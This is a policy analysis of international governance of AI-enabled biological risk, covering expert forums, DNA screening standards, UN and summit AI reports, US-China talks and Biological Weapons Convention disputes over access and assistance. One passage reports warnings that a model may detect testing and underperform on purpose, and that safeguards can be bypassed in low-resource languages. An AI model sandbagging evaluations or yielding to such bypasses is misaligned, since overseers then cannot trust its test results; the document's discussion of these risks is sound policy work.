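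**The forums can keep rivals talking.** In December 2025, a Russian university endorsed INHR's recommendations alongside American and Chinese organisations, the same month that Russia was blocking the agenda of the BWC's annual meeting. Such contacts are useful when official talks stall, because diplomats can see from them where agreement might be possible. Agreement among experts does not mean that their governments agree, though, and experts from countries with strict political controls may not feel free to depart from the official position.

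### Who chooses the members, and who pays?

Five of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's text also have people among the AIxBio Global Forum's named members: Concordia AI, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio, Tianjin University and the United Services Institution of India. Three documents calling for safeguards may therefore represent fewer independent opinions than they seem to. People who think the biological danger is exaggerated also have little reason to join these forums.

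NTI replies, at least for the evaluation group, that private meetings let testers discuss the limits of their methods candidly, and that the group will publish its findings. This is a good defence of technical work, because outsiders can check a reporting template or a set of test sequences themselves, but a weaker one of general statements about risk, whose authority comes mostly from who signed them.

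Donors also link the forums. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, supports both IBBIS and the INHR/CNAS dialogue. Sentinel Bio funds the SBRC and endorsed INHR's text, and one of the consortium's moderators is moving to a job there. Nothing suggests either donor dictated a conclusion, but if both changed their priorities, much of this work could stop.

The SBRC could face that risk soon, as its current funding lasts until the end of 2026. It is asking for between $162,500 and $539,800 for 2027. With the full amount, it expects to have standards ready for mandatory screening by mid-2027. With $305,500, it would finish in late 2027, possibly after the US screening policy takes full effect in October. A government that intends to rely on these standards could remove the uncertainty by funding the full request, which would cost far less than writing its own.

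Companies pay the SBRC over $100,000 a year in fees, about a fifth of its full budget request. The fees make it less dependent on donors, but DNA suppliers and software makers then help write the rules by which regulators may judge them. The organisers respond that standards need industry leadership to keep up with AI and avoid disrupting useful research. They also have over 40 advisers who pay no fee. Regulators should still set the pass mark themselves, as NIST does.

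No forum can force a supplier to screen orders or a developer to test its models. The organisers expect governments to turn good practice into rules. That could happen in the United States, where NIST will set the standards that certified suppliers must meet. If NIST used the consortium's voluntary definitions, suppliers would have to follow them to sell to federally funded laboratories.

It is fair to complain about duplicated meetings, but duplication can help in testing. UNIDIR has held expert discussions on science advice for the BWC, in addition to the treaty's own talks. Lopez Conte reports that participants drew on the experience of the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and the chemical weapons treaty's science board. A specialist could easily spend several weeks a year giving the same presentation at different meetings. In testing, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium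 (EBRC, 2025) noted that IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA were all developing ways to assess suppliers' screening. NIST now gives all three the same sequences, so suppliers can choose a tester and the results remain comparable.

Poorer countries are the most obviously missing from these forums. The 13 countries that INHR lists include none in Africa or Latin America, although the dialogue is open to more countries and an organisation from Guinea endorsed the result. The new evaluation group draws only on China, the EU, Britain and the United States. The AIxBio Global Forum has a wider membership, including people from Nigeria, India and Jordan, but more than half of the 40 people listed under its statement work for American or British organisations. The InterAcademy Partnership's Trieste trial included experts from 32 countries, so wider participation is possible.

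The organisers agree that membership should be wider. At the Forum's first meeting, participants wanted to involve countries without advanced AI, and one said that the benefits would take investment but "the risks will come for free". The SBRC wants to recruit outside Europe and North America, starting with its contacts in China and Latin America, but warns that parts of Asia may need a slower approach. Work in new regions is also among the first things it would slow down on a smaller budget. The evaluation group has a better reason for its narrow membership, since few other countries have institutes that test models. But countries without one will have to rely on the published results, so NTI should at least ask their health and science ministries whether the reporting template makes sense to them.

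### Bringing technical experts into official talks

Expert forums have knowledge that diplomats often lack, but they don't have diplomats' authority. *Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity* (Namdeo and Zhang, 2024) connects the growing role of science diplomacy to changes in how scientists and companies organise biotechnology. *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, a German Marshall Fund article from about September 2026 by Yukimasa Matsuzawa, Dan Hanfling and Adam Tewell, proposes combining knowledge and authority more directly, by having governments give technical experts a regular place in existing diplomatic and security work. It argues that the world does not need more biosecurity institutions.

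They divide the work into preventing a crisis, preparing for one, responding and recovering. Before an emergency, experts would help with safeguards such as DNA screening. When one began, they would use the contacts they had already made to find laboratories, vaccines and specialists quickly. A continuous supply of "biological intelligence" would support all four stages, combining disease data and genome analysis with information about AI, supply chains and politics.

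Suppose a government learns that someone abroad has used an AI tool to design a dangerous toxin. Today its foreign ministry might need days to find people who understand both the tool and the toxin, and then more time to reach their counterparts. Under this proposal, those specialists would already work with the ministry and know whom to call. The informal forums would still be useful because many of these people would meet there.

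The proposal does not include a budget, say which ministry should lead or explain how governments would protect secrets when outside experts join the talks. It also gives experts no new power, so a government could hear their advice and still block a decision. But it has a large practical advantage over most reforms of the BWC because it does not require consensus. Each government chooses its own delegation, so any of them could send an AI evaluator or a DNA screening specialist to the next meeting. Donors could reserve some places in the BWC's existing sponsorship programme for specialists from countries that cannot afford to send them.

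## What do the new government channels on AI add?

Since 2023 governments have built four official channels for AI: a scientific panel and dialogue at the UN, a series of summits with its own expert report, a network of national testing institutes, and direct talks between the United States and China. These channels bring AI expertise that the BWC lacks, and the experts on both the UN panel and the summit report take biological misuse seriously. But none of the channels has produced a binding commitment on AI-enabled biological risk. The US-China talks could do the most to prevent a new race for biological weapons, yet the main public accounts of them do not mention biology.

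### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others discuss it. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. They serve as individuals, and include two from the United States, two from China and one each from Russia and Iran.

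The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. In the BWC, the US objection alone would have blocked the appointments.

The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, less than a year after the General Assembly created it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It gives no reference for the first claim. The second is easier to support, because the Boston trial found no significant effect on beginners but could not rule one out.

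Two of the panel's more general warnings are probably more useful to people who test models for biological uplift. A model may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse on purpose. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, so a government that relied on tests in English could trust safeguards that a user could get past by writing in another language.

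The resolution that created the panel confines both it and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", which seriously limits what the panel can do on this subject. The panel's members conclude that the military side of chemical and biological misuse falls outside their mandate. They may therefore study whether a model could help a terrorist make a toxin but not whether it could help an army do so, although the technical answer might be nearly the same.

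The United Nations (2026) announced that governments would hear the findings at the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and that the first full report would follow in 2027. The Dialogue cannot make rules. The panel also plans short briefs on single subjects between its yearly reports. Its first list of possible subjects includes the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not biology. But the list is open, and the panel's members say they are ready to take on tasks that governments set. A group of UN members could ask for a brief on biological misuse without waiting for the BWC's member states to agree.

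### The AI summits and their scientific report

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, named biotechnology as one of the fields where the risks of advanced AI worried them most. The ministerial statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024, which China did not join, was more specific. It described severe risks from a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons.

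Also in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. This is the summits' most practical contribution to biosecurity, though Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own thresholds. The ministers had also hoped to develop shared thresholds, but each company still sets its own.

Later hosts chose other themes. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused largely on investment and the public benefits of AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India hosted the next summit on 16–20 February 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the first opportunity for the Global South to lead on AI governance. It was a good chance to involve countries that had only a marginal role in earlier summits, but the series has no fixed agenda, so there is no guarantee that future hosts will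 return to biology.

The summits' other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. As Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, while more than 100 experts contributed and together had full control of the text. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. Its main findings on biology were:

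- Leading models matched or exceeded experts on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions about fixing problems in virology experiments.
- AI agents could operate biological AI tools and laboratory equipment, and could carry out several stages of a research project.
- Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.
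- Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools that researchers surveyed had any safeguards.

The last finding may matter most to governments, because the developers of the leading language models already restrict them. But many of the 375 tools it covers may be harmless and need no safeguards. The finding about o3 is the most dated, since OpenAI released that model in April 2025.

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the report's findings would inform discussions at the summit in India, but no government has to respond to them. The UN panel's report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the AIxBio Global Forum's statement. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate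 groups had written them.

### The network of testing institutes

National AI institutes started a network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out the word "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes.

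The members' early joint exercises focused on testing methods. They compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The exercises did not measure biological uplift, but they showed how much results can depend on a test's language and setup, which matters just as much in biology.

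Governments have worked together in smaller groups to test AI models' biological capabilities. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and biology was one of the subjects. They published general results but not the dangerous details.

There are good reasons to keep such a group small. A question that tests whether a model can help make a weapon may contain a useful hint, and each extra institute that holds it increases the risk of a leak. Questions also lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, because the model can then memorise the answers.

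The network could still share more than it does. If the British institute wanted to know whether its biological tests worked in Japanese, its Japanese counterpart could run a harmless version, with questions on topics such as growing ordinary laboratory bacteria, and report how far the scores differed from those in English. Neither institute would need to reveal a dangerous question. This would still leave out China, which is one reason the non-governmental evaluation group that NTI and Concordia AI formed in August 2026 is useful.

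### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting, reportedly planned for September, as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

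Before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

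On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

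The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December.

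None of these accounts mentions biological weapons. Biology was also not among the main points of the declaration that Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued in Shenzhen. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarises it as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Officials may have discussed biology in private, but neither the United States nor China has publicly promised the other anything about it.

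The alert channel could still carry a biological warning. Suppose an American company closes the account of a user in Shanghai who has spent weeks asking how to make a virus more dangerous. The user could switch to an open-weight model, which the American company cannot monitor, so the Chinese police are best placed to investigate. But it is unclear whether a blocked request counts as a "serious incident", and if officials have to decide that when the case arises, the warning could arrive too late. The two governments could agree now on a few examples that always justify a call, including suspected work on a biological weapon.

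### Why belief in a rival's weapons could matter

Most concern about AI and biology is about what models can do. Nathan Paxton argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published during Xi's visit in September, that what governments believe about each other may matter more. A country might start a biological weapons programme because it thinks a rival has one, even if AI has helped that rival very little.

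His argument starts from how hard it is to judge intent when the same tools can be used to make vaccines and weapons. Anthropic faced this problem when it investigated misuse of its models. It considered the pathogen involved and the user's country, institution and attempts to hide their identity. In one case, its model gave a user information because the user's stated aim was to weaken a pathogen. If intent is hard to judge for a company with full records of a conversation, it will be harder for a foreign intelligence agency.

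Leaders have to fill this gap with their own interpretation. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that they tend to assume the worst about rivals, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Prominent Americans now talk about keeping China away from the best AI, while others warn that the technology might end humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both could see their exclusion as a threat and also become more suspicious of American biology. Each side might then expand its defensive research and mistake the other's for preparation to attack, which political scientists call a security dilemma.

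This happened during the Second World War, when Britain and the United States built biological weapons programmes partly because they feared a German one. Allied investigators later found that Germany had done very little offensive work.

Paxton writes that Chinese leaders "may" or "could" change their view of American biological research, but he offers no evidence that they have. He also accepts that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons, so a worried government has good reasons to prefer something else. China and the United States can both already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The argument depends on leaders coming to believe that AI has made biological weapons controllable enough to be useful in a war. If they don't, fear of a rival's programme is more likely to lead to spending on vaccines and detection than to a weapons programme.

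Still, the argument reveals a drawback of public warnings. A company that describes its model as nearly able to replace a weapons specialist may persuade its own government to regulate, but it may also persuade a foreign government that it is falling behind. Companies should still publish their test results, giving what a model failed to do as much prominence as what it achieved.

### What reassurance would take

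A country can reassure others that it is not making biological weapons by taking actions that a violator would find difficult. A promise alone does not reassure them, because a country with a secret programme would make the same promise.

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 5% chance that the United States has a secret weapons programme, and then learn that it has opened a laboratory that uses AI to predict dangerous viruses. They think the United States would be 90% likely to open such a laboratory if it had a programme and 60% likely if it only wanted better vaccines. Their estimate should then rise only slightly, from 5% to about 7%. The security dilemma arises because frightened leaders may react as though the evidence were much stronger.

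Now suppose the United States invites Chinese scientists to visit the laboratory. If a country with a secret programme would do so 5% of the time, and an innocent one 50% of the time, the invitation should reduce the estimate to under 1%. Not inviting them would raise it to about 13%. The figures are invented, but they show why an action that is risky for a violator reassures more than a statement.

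In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to use visits in this way, opening their biological sites to one another to settle doubts about the old Soviet programme. Teams visited several civilian sites first, but the process broke down over access to military ones, so they never reached the places that caused the most suspicion.

The United States and China could begin with something less sensitive, by jointly confirming that the BWC covers agents designed with AI and then describing their AI-related biodefence work in their annual BWC declarations. Their planned exchange on testing could include general findings about what models still cannot do in biology. Visits could come later, with limits to protect commercial and military secrets. The joint confirmation would have little value unless the other steps followed, but it would allow officials to discuss a subject that their leaders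 have so far left out of their public statements.

### How the channels compare with the BWC

| Channel | Who takes part | What they may discuss | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 scientists, then governments, companies and others | AI outside the military domain | The Dialogue discusses them but cannot make rules |
| AI summits and Safety Report | Governments and companies that the host invites, and over 100 experts | Whatever the host chooses; the Report covers general-purpose AI | They inform voluntary statements |
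| Network of AI institutes | Institutes from nine countries and the EU at its founding | How to test models | Each member decides whether to use them |
| US-China talks | Two governments | Anything both accept, including military AI | Mostly private, with no published duty to act |
| BWC | Nearly 190 countries | Biological weapons, including military programmes | Collective decisions need consensus |

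Of these channels, only the BWC has a legal ban and a procedure for complaints about violations. It is also the only one where nearly every government can discuss both terrorists and state weapons programmes. The other channels have regular access to people who study or test advanced AI, which BWC members still lack.

Nobody is currently responsible for passing findings from one channel to another. Suppose the UN panel concludes in its 2027 report that AI agents let people with basic training complete work that used to require a specialist. The officials who hear this at the Dialogue will mostly work on digital policy. BWC diplomats will be preparing for their Review Conference that year and may not read a general report on AI.

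Any BWC member could solve this by submitting the panel's findings to the Review Conference as a working paper, which doesn't require consensus. The paper could also cover topics the panel may leave out, such as the implications for military laboratories.

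## Why do many countries tie safeguards to access and assistance?

Many developing countries see access to peaceful biology as what they get in return for joining the BWC. Article X promises this access to every member, so a safeguard that keeps them from equipment, data or AI models can look like a broken promise. Exporting countries reply that the same treaty obliges them to refuse some transfers. In early December 2026 this old dispute was still one of the main obstacles to the assistance mechanism, and therefore to the science mechanism.

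### What Article X promises

Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, states parties have a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of what they need to use biology peacefully, and a duty to make that exchange easier. It covers equipment and materials as well as "scientific and technological information". States that are able to must also help advance biology for purposes such as preventing disease. The article also requires states to carry out the treaty in a way that avoids hampering each other's economic or technological development.

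In *BWC Article X*, Shearer, Vahey and colleagues (2025) trace the promise to a 1971 Soviet-bloc draft that borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise gave an extra reason to join the convention to countries that had never considered making biological weapons and so had nothing to give up. One interviewee called this exchange a "grand bargain".

Article X's promise conflicts with Article III when an exporter has doubts about a buyer. Suppose a company wants to sell a fermenter to a foreign vaccine plant. Article X favours the sale, but Article III forbids it if the plant would use the fermenter to make weapons, and neither article defines how sure the exporter must be. Refusing every doubtful sale reduces the risk of supplying a weapons programme, but it also denies equipment to many honest laboratories.

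Article X doesn't set a minimum amount of help, so a rich country can run a few training courses and claim to have complied. But Shearer and colleagues point out that if compliance meant meeting every request, a single unmet request would put all states parties in breach.

### Two views of a refused export

Cuba, Iran and Venezuela lead the complaints, objecting above all to "unilateral coercive measures", their term for sanctions and embargoes that countries impose on their own authority. They argue that these measures breach Article X by keeping medical and laboratory supplies from them. Exporting governments answer that sanctions normally exempt medicine and humanitarian goods, and that they refuse very few export licences.

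The low refusal figures can understate how much licensing restricts buyers. Shearer and colleagues note that the figures leave out sales that suppliers never attempt because they dislike the paperwork or fear upsetting a government in whose market they do business. A low average can also hide frequent refusals for one buyer. If a country refuses 50 of 10,000 licence applications, its refusal rate is 0.5%. But if an institute made 20 of those applications and the country refused ten of them, the institute was denied half of what it tried to buy.

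In August 2026 the Working Group debated whether the assistance mechanism should examine refusals and recommend ways to prevent them. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Australia wanted to delete the whole passage. Its delegate argued that the mechanism should not review sovereign decisions, that a licensing system is not robust if officials can't refuse, and that refusals depend on the buyer, not the buyer's country. The United States, Japan and Spain agreed. Canada objected only to the part about refusals, and the Netherlands could accept a discussion of obstacles in general.

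Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Niger and Togo wanted to keep the passage. The support from Niger and Togo suggests that the complaint extends beyond the countries under the heaviest sanctions.

India then worked on a compromise with both camps. According to the United Nations transcript of 19 August, India explained that the mechanism's largest body would discuss "opportunities and obstacles" and could publish factual reports. Importing countries could raise refusals there, while exporting countries would keep control of their decisions. Two days later the United States was still not ready to accept the text. It wanted reports to be optional, while Iran wanted them guaranteed, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. CBW Events records one success that day, when delegates accepted a paragraph on transfer restrictions after rewriting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences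 had agreed.

### What the Australia Group controls

The Australia Group, which began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, has 42 member countries plus the EU. Members agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, write them into national law and decide on each licence themselves. When a member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Several suppliers may therefore turn down a laboratory at once.

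Shearer and colleagues report that critics complain most about secrecy. A buyer who never learns the reason for a refusal cannot contest it or fix the problem. Some delegations want the BWC to run its own export controls, or to create a body that would rule on disputed refusals. Opponents fear that a system run by consensus would be weaker. One defender of the Group argued that its rules already treat all its members' customers alike.

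The controls apply to AI only in limited cases, and the lists do not appear to name AI models or training data. Since 2021 the lists have included certain software that lets DNA synthesisers design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. They also cover "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop or produce a listed item, but not basic research or anything already public. An unpublished tool built to improve production of a listed toxin might count as technology, but a general protein design model or a public sequence database probably would not.

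Members can also add controls of their own. In January 2025 the United States began requiring licences for some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because the data they produce could be used to train biological AI models. These rules are poorly suited to models that run on a developer's own servers, because users abroad receive the model's answers but not the model.

### What the Johns Hopkins interviews found

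Shearer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University interviewed 48 experts from 26 countries between June 2024 and January 2025 to find out what governments expect from Article X. Of the 35 interviews, 18 were with BWC delegations, 7 with staff of international organisations and 10 with independent experts. The researchers sorted the answers by theme and counted how often each came up.

Most interviewees supported export controls, across regions and income groups. Some from non-aligned countries said that controls make cooperation easier, because a seller worries less about a buyer with good safeguards. This is evidence that the loudest critics don't speak for all developing countries. But most delegations never answered the invitation, and the researchers had to use published statements for several of the governments that care most about sanctions because they could not interview them. Support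 is therefore probably lower overall than among the interviewees.

Interviewees widely agreed that countries could do more to help each other, but disagreed about what the help should be for. Delegations from poorer countries more often wanted laboratories, technology and general health capacity, while those from richer countries tended to favour work on deliberate threats and national laws.

The BWC's database of requests and offers has the same mismatch. It held 76 requests and 30 offers, and no interviewee could name a partnership that had started there. Countries seeking help often go directly to the treaty's small support unit. The unit has reportedly made some successful matches, but the database doesn't record them.

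The researchers propose sorting assistance into three tiers. Compulsory contributions would pay for work at the core of the treaty, such as laboratory security and national laws against biological weapons. Voluntary contributions would pay for broader health projects, and the mechanism would match donors to recipients. The third tier, commercial biotechnology, would stay outside the mechanism. Training officials to oversee synthesis screening would fit the first tier, and giving a public health laboratory access to an AI tool for vaccine design would fit the second. The division is sensible because governments could agree to fund the first tier without settling their argument about development.

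### When an AI safeguard looks like exclusion

The August arguments were mainly about goods, sanctions and money, but they apply equally to managed access to AI models. Suppose a vaccine institute in Senegal asks to use a model that answers difficult virology questions, and the developer refuses because it cannot check the institute's safety record. The developer considers this ordinary caution, but the institute sees that a rival in Boston has the model and, without an explanation, cannot tell whether it was refused because of its laboratory or its country.

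A biological AI tool fits Article X's phrase "scientific and technological information" quite well. However, the article binds governments, and several of the study's interviewees stressed that governments cannot force private companies to make a sale. A developer that refuses the institute on its own initiative therefore breaks no treaty commitment. A government would find it harder to justify ordering developers to shut out whole countries, since Australia defends export controls on the grounds that decisions depend on the buyer.

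Restricting data creates a further grievance, because many of the samples come from countries with frequent outbreaks. Scientists there could reasonably object if they supplied virus sequences and then did not qualify to use the model trained on them. Uganda's delegate made a similar point in August about who should sit on the scientific body, saying that the country has "very rich outbreaks" and that he would be shocked if others discussed them without Uganda.

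Four measures could satisfy much of what each side wants.

| Measure | What countries seeking access would gain | What exporters and developers would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | They know what to fix before applying | The final decision |
| Reasons for refusal and a second review | A chance to correct mistakes | Secret intelligence, and freedom from an international court |
| Shared benefits | Use of tools and medicines made with their data | Control over the most dangerous data |
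| Training | Staff and laboratories that can meet the criteria | More confidence that users will work safely |

In the example, the developer would tell the Senegalese institute that it lacked a trained biosafety officer and secure user accounts. A donor could pay for both, and a different reviewer would consider the institute's second application. Published criteria might also help a dishonest applicant prepare, so developers should disclose the conditions but not how they detect fraud.

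Appeals are the hardest of the four to agree on. Exporting states will not let an international body overrule them, so the government or company that refused a request would have to review the appeal itself. Shearer and colleagues suggest countries could also raise disputes through the consultations Article V already allows, or study recurring barriers instead of judging individual cases.

Shared benefits may take the longest to negotiate. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) describes a similar deal, in which countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In November, negotiators were still aiming to finish it by May 2027.

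Training is the easiest place to start. Shearer and colleagues give the example of a government that received help with its annual BWC declaration and then taught its neighbours.

### The proposed assistance mechanism

The assistance mechanism would fill another gap that Guterres listed in his December message, according to The Brussels Times. It would have three parts.

| Part | Members or contributors | Job | Unresolved in August 2026 |
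|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group | All states parties | Oversee the mechanism and discuss cooperation | How it should deal with obstacles and report on them |
| Steering Group | 20 or 25 states parties (delegates cited both figures) | Manage the fund | Whether other countries and donors may attend |
| Trust fund | Voluntary donors | Pay for assistance | Whether anyone except states parties may give |

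Early versions would have financed the fund through compulsory contributions. India reminded delegates in August that they had switched to voluntary contributions for the sake of consensus. Countries hoping for assistance gave up predictable funding, and the fund now depends on attracting donors.

That makes donors' privileges a sensitive subject. In February delegates discussed letting a country observe the Steering Group if it gave more than 10% of the yearly target. The threshold for other donors would be 20%. CBW Events reports that some feared this would give funders too much influence, while others thought donors would be reluctant to give without observer status. In August Russia said that a role for donors could look like "buying seats". Samoa wanted any state party to be able to attend, since small countries lack the staff for full membership but may have projects under discussion.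 Australia feared that open meetings would become slow and political, and pointed out that every country would already have a place in the Advisory Group.

Delegates also spent negotiating time on much smaller matters. In December 2025 they debated whether the Advisory Group should meet next to the annual Meeting of States Parties or as an item on its agenda. CBW Events overheard one delegate remark bitterly that people dying of preventable diseases would surely be grateful.

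### Who may pay into the fund?

The draft would let UN agencies, regional organisations, foundations, universities, non-profits and companies contribute. On 18 August, more than 20 delegations, including Germany and the Gambia, supported a wide pool of donors. Only the United States opposed it. When Russia asked why, the American delegate warned of outside pressure and said that money from multi-billion-dollar corporations would create "massive conflicts of interest".

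The American worry is reasonable in the case of AI companies. A developer could pay to train regulators in 20 countries and later ask those regulators for lenient rules on its models. But the draft already requires states parties to approve outside donors through a silence procedure, under which an offer goes ahead only if no government objects by a deadline. The United States could therefore block any company it distrusted.

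The US position would also shut out the EU, which is not a state party. The Netherlands said it would probably not contribute on its own if the EU could not. A narrower rule that admitted public bodies and foundations, but not companies that sell AI models or synthetic DNA, would address the US concern while costing the fund much less money.

Canada and South Africa, which led the small-group talks, tried splitting the paragraph so that delegates could first approve contributions from states parties. Niger refused to accept that part without the rest. The session ended without agreement, and Canada and South Africa offered to continue consultations before December.

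### Why the two mechanisms depend on each other

If delegates approved the science mechanism first and left assistance for later, countries that mainly want assistance would lose much of their leverage. Governments that mainly want scientific advice have the same reason not to approve assistance first. According to CBW Events, Meyer proposed in December 2024 that both be adopted together, along with a cooperation fund. Many delegations supported the proposal, but he could not get consensus.

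On 18 August Iran asked to reorder paragraphs in the assistance text to match the layout of the science text, and nobody objected.

Some delegates have suggested moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. This would end the need to balance safeguards against assistance, because that treaty has no equivalent of Article X. It might produce a scientific body sooner, but poorer countries would have little reason to support one. Governments that want scientific advice through the BWC could improve their chances by pledging money to the fund before the 2027 Review Conference, so that countries seeking assistance would have something definite to gain from a deal.

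## How can international guidance be adapted to national contexts?

Countries can choose their own laws, agencies and timetables for carrying out international guidance, as long as they keep the few rules on which other countries' safety depends. Passing national rules can take many years. Kenya, for example, drafted a biosecurity bill in 2010 and was still reviewing it ten years later.

Article IV of the BWC obliges each state party to prevent biological weapons but lets its government decide how. UNODA (2023) explains in its guide to implementing the treaty that there is no agreed checklist of measures. Even countries where a treaty becomes domestic law on ratification need their own legislation, because the BWC sets no criminal penalties and does not specify which authority should control transfers.

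### Finding the gaps

Most governments already have some relevant law. A country with no biological weapons act may still have customs rules on dangerous goods, an anti-terrorism law and veterinary regulations that each cover part of the subject. UNODA advises officials to list these first and compare them with the Biological Weapons Convention. They can then write an action plan that sets a deadline, a responsible body and the necessary resources for each missing measure.

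VERTIC's *NIM publishes BWC and CWC legislation survey templates* (2021) announced public templates for surveying national legislation on the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Security Council resolution 1540. A government worried about AI could add its own questions, such as whether police may seize digital designs and whether any official can order a developer to restrict a model.

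Laws that don't mention AI can still be useful. Niue, a Pacific island country with fewer than 2,000 people, passed a Biological Weapons Convention Act in 2018. It lets inspectors enter a place where they reasonably expect to find relevant information, question people there, copy documents and use computers to examine data. Those powers would help inspectors investigate an AI-designed toxin, although Niue would probably need foreign experts to interpret the files.

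Officials can also look at what similar countries have done. UNIDIR and VERTIC have built a database of national BWC measures, which was the subject of a side event in December 2023, according to the United Nations' *BWC Side events* (2023). An earlier VERTIC study compared the laws of 131 states parties against 95 criteria, which gives an idea of how much there is to check.

Of the 193 states parties to the treaty banning chemical weapons, 130 (67%) have laws covering all the basic measures, according to OPCW (2025), the organisation that oversees the treaty. Another 36 (19%) have laws covering some of them, and 27 (14%) have either passed no law or not reported one. BWC members have probably not done better, because the chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997 and has far more staff to help its members. The figures also don't measure whether anyone enforces these laws.

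### Choosing who is responsible

Biological weapons concern many parts of a government, from the attorney general to plant health inspectors. BWC members have therefore agreed to encourage each country to name a national contact point. In some countries this official only passes on messages, while in others the official brings the ministries together and finds money for the work.

AI makes it harder to choose which agency should carry out international guidance, because the officials who understand models often work in a digital ministry, while those who understand pathogens work in health, agriculture or defence. Creating a new agency would be slow and, for a small country, expensive. It is usually better to give each task to the body that already inspects or licenses the activity, and let it borrow specialists from the others. One office still has to settle disputes between these bodies,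 and the prime minister's office is often the only one with enough authority.

### Law, licence, grant or code?

A government can turn the same piece of guidance into four kinds of rule.

- **A law** can apply to everyone and carry prison terms, but parliament may take years to pass it. Only a law can create a crime or give police new powers to search.
- **A licence condition** binds companies and laboratories that already need official permission to operate. The regulator can often change it without returning to parliament.
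- **A funding rule** binds anyone who takes public money. It can start quickly but does not reach privately funded work, which is the main gap in the new US screening policy.
- **A voluntary code** can start at once and may influence scientists who would resent an inspector. It has no penalty unless an employer or journal adds one.

These tools work best together. A government could adopt a code and a funding rule this year while its lawyers draft a criminal law. UNODA recommends that countries short of staff and money phase in measures, starting with basic prohibitions, penalties and controls and adding details later.

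The order also depends on the country. UNODA suggests that a small island state might begin with controls on transfers, while a landlocked country with a large biotechnology industry might have different priorities.

### Training people and checking results

CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) points out that companies can contribute to weapons programmes without the knowledge of authorities in their host country. A law does little to prevent this if customs officers cannot recognise the equipment or university staff do not know the rules exist.

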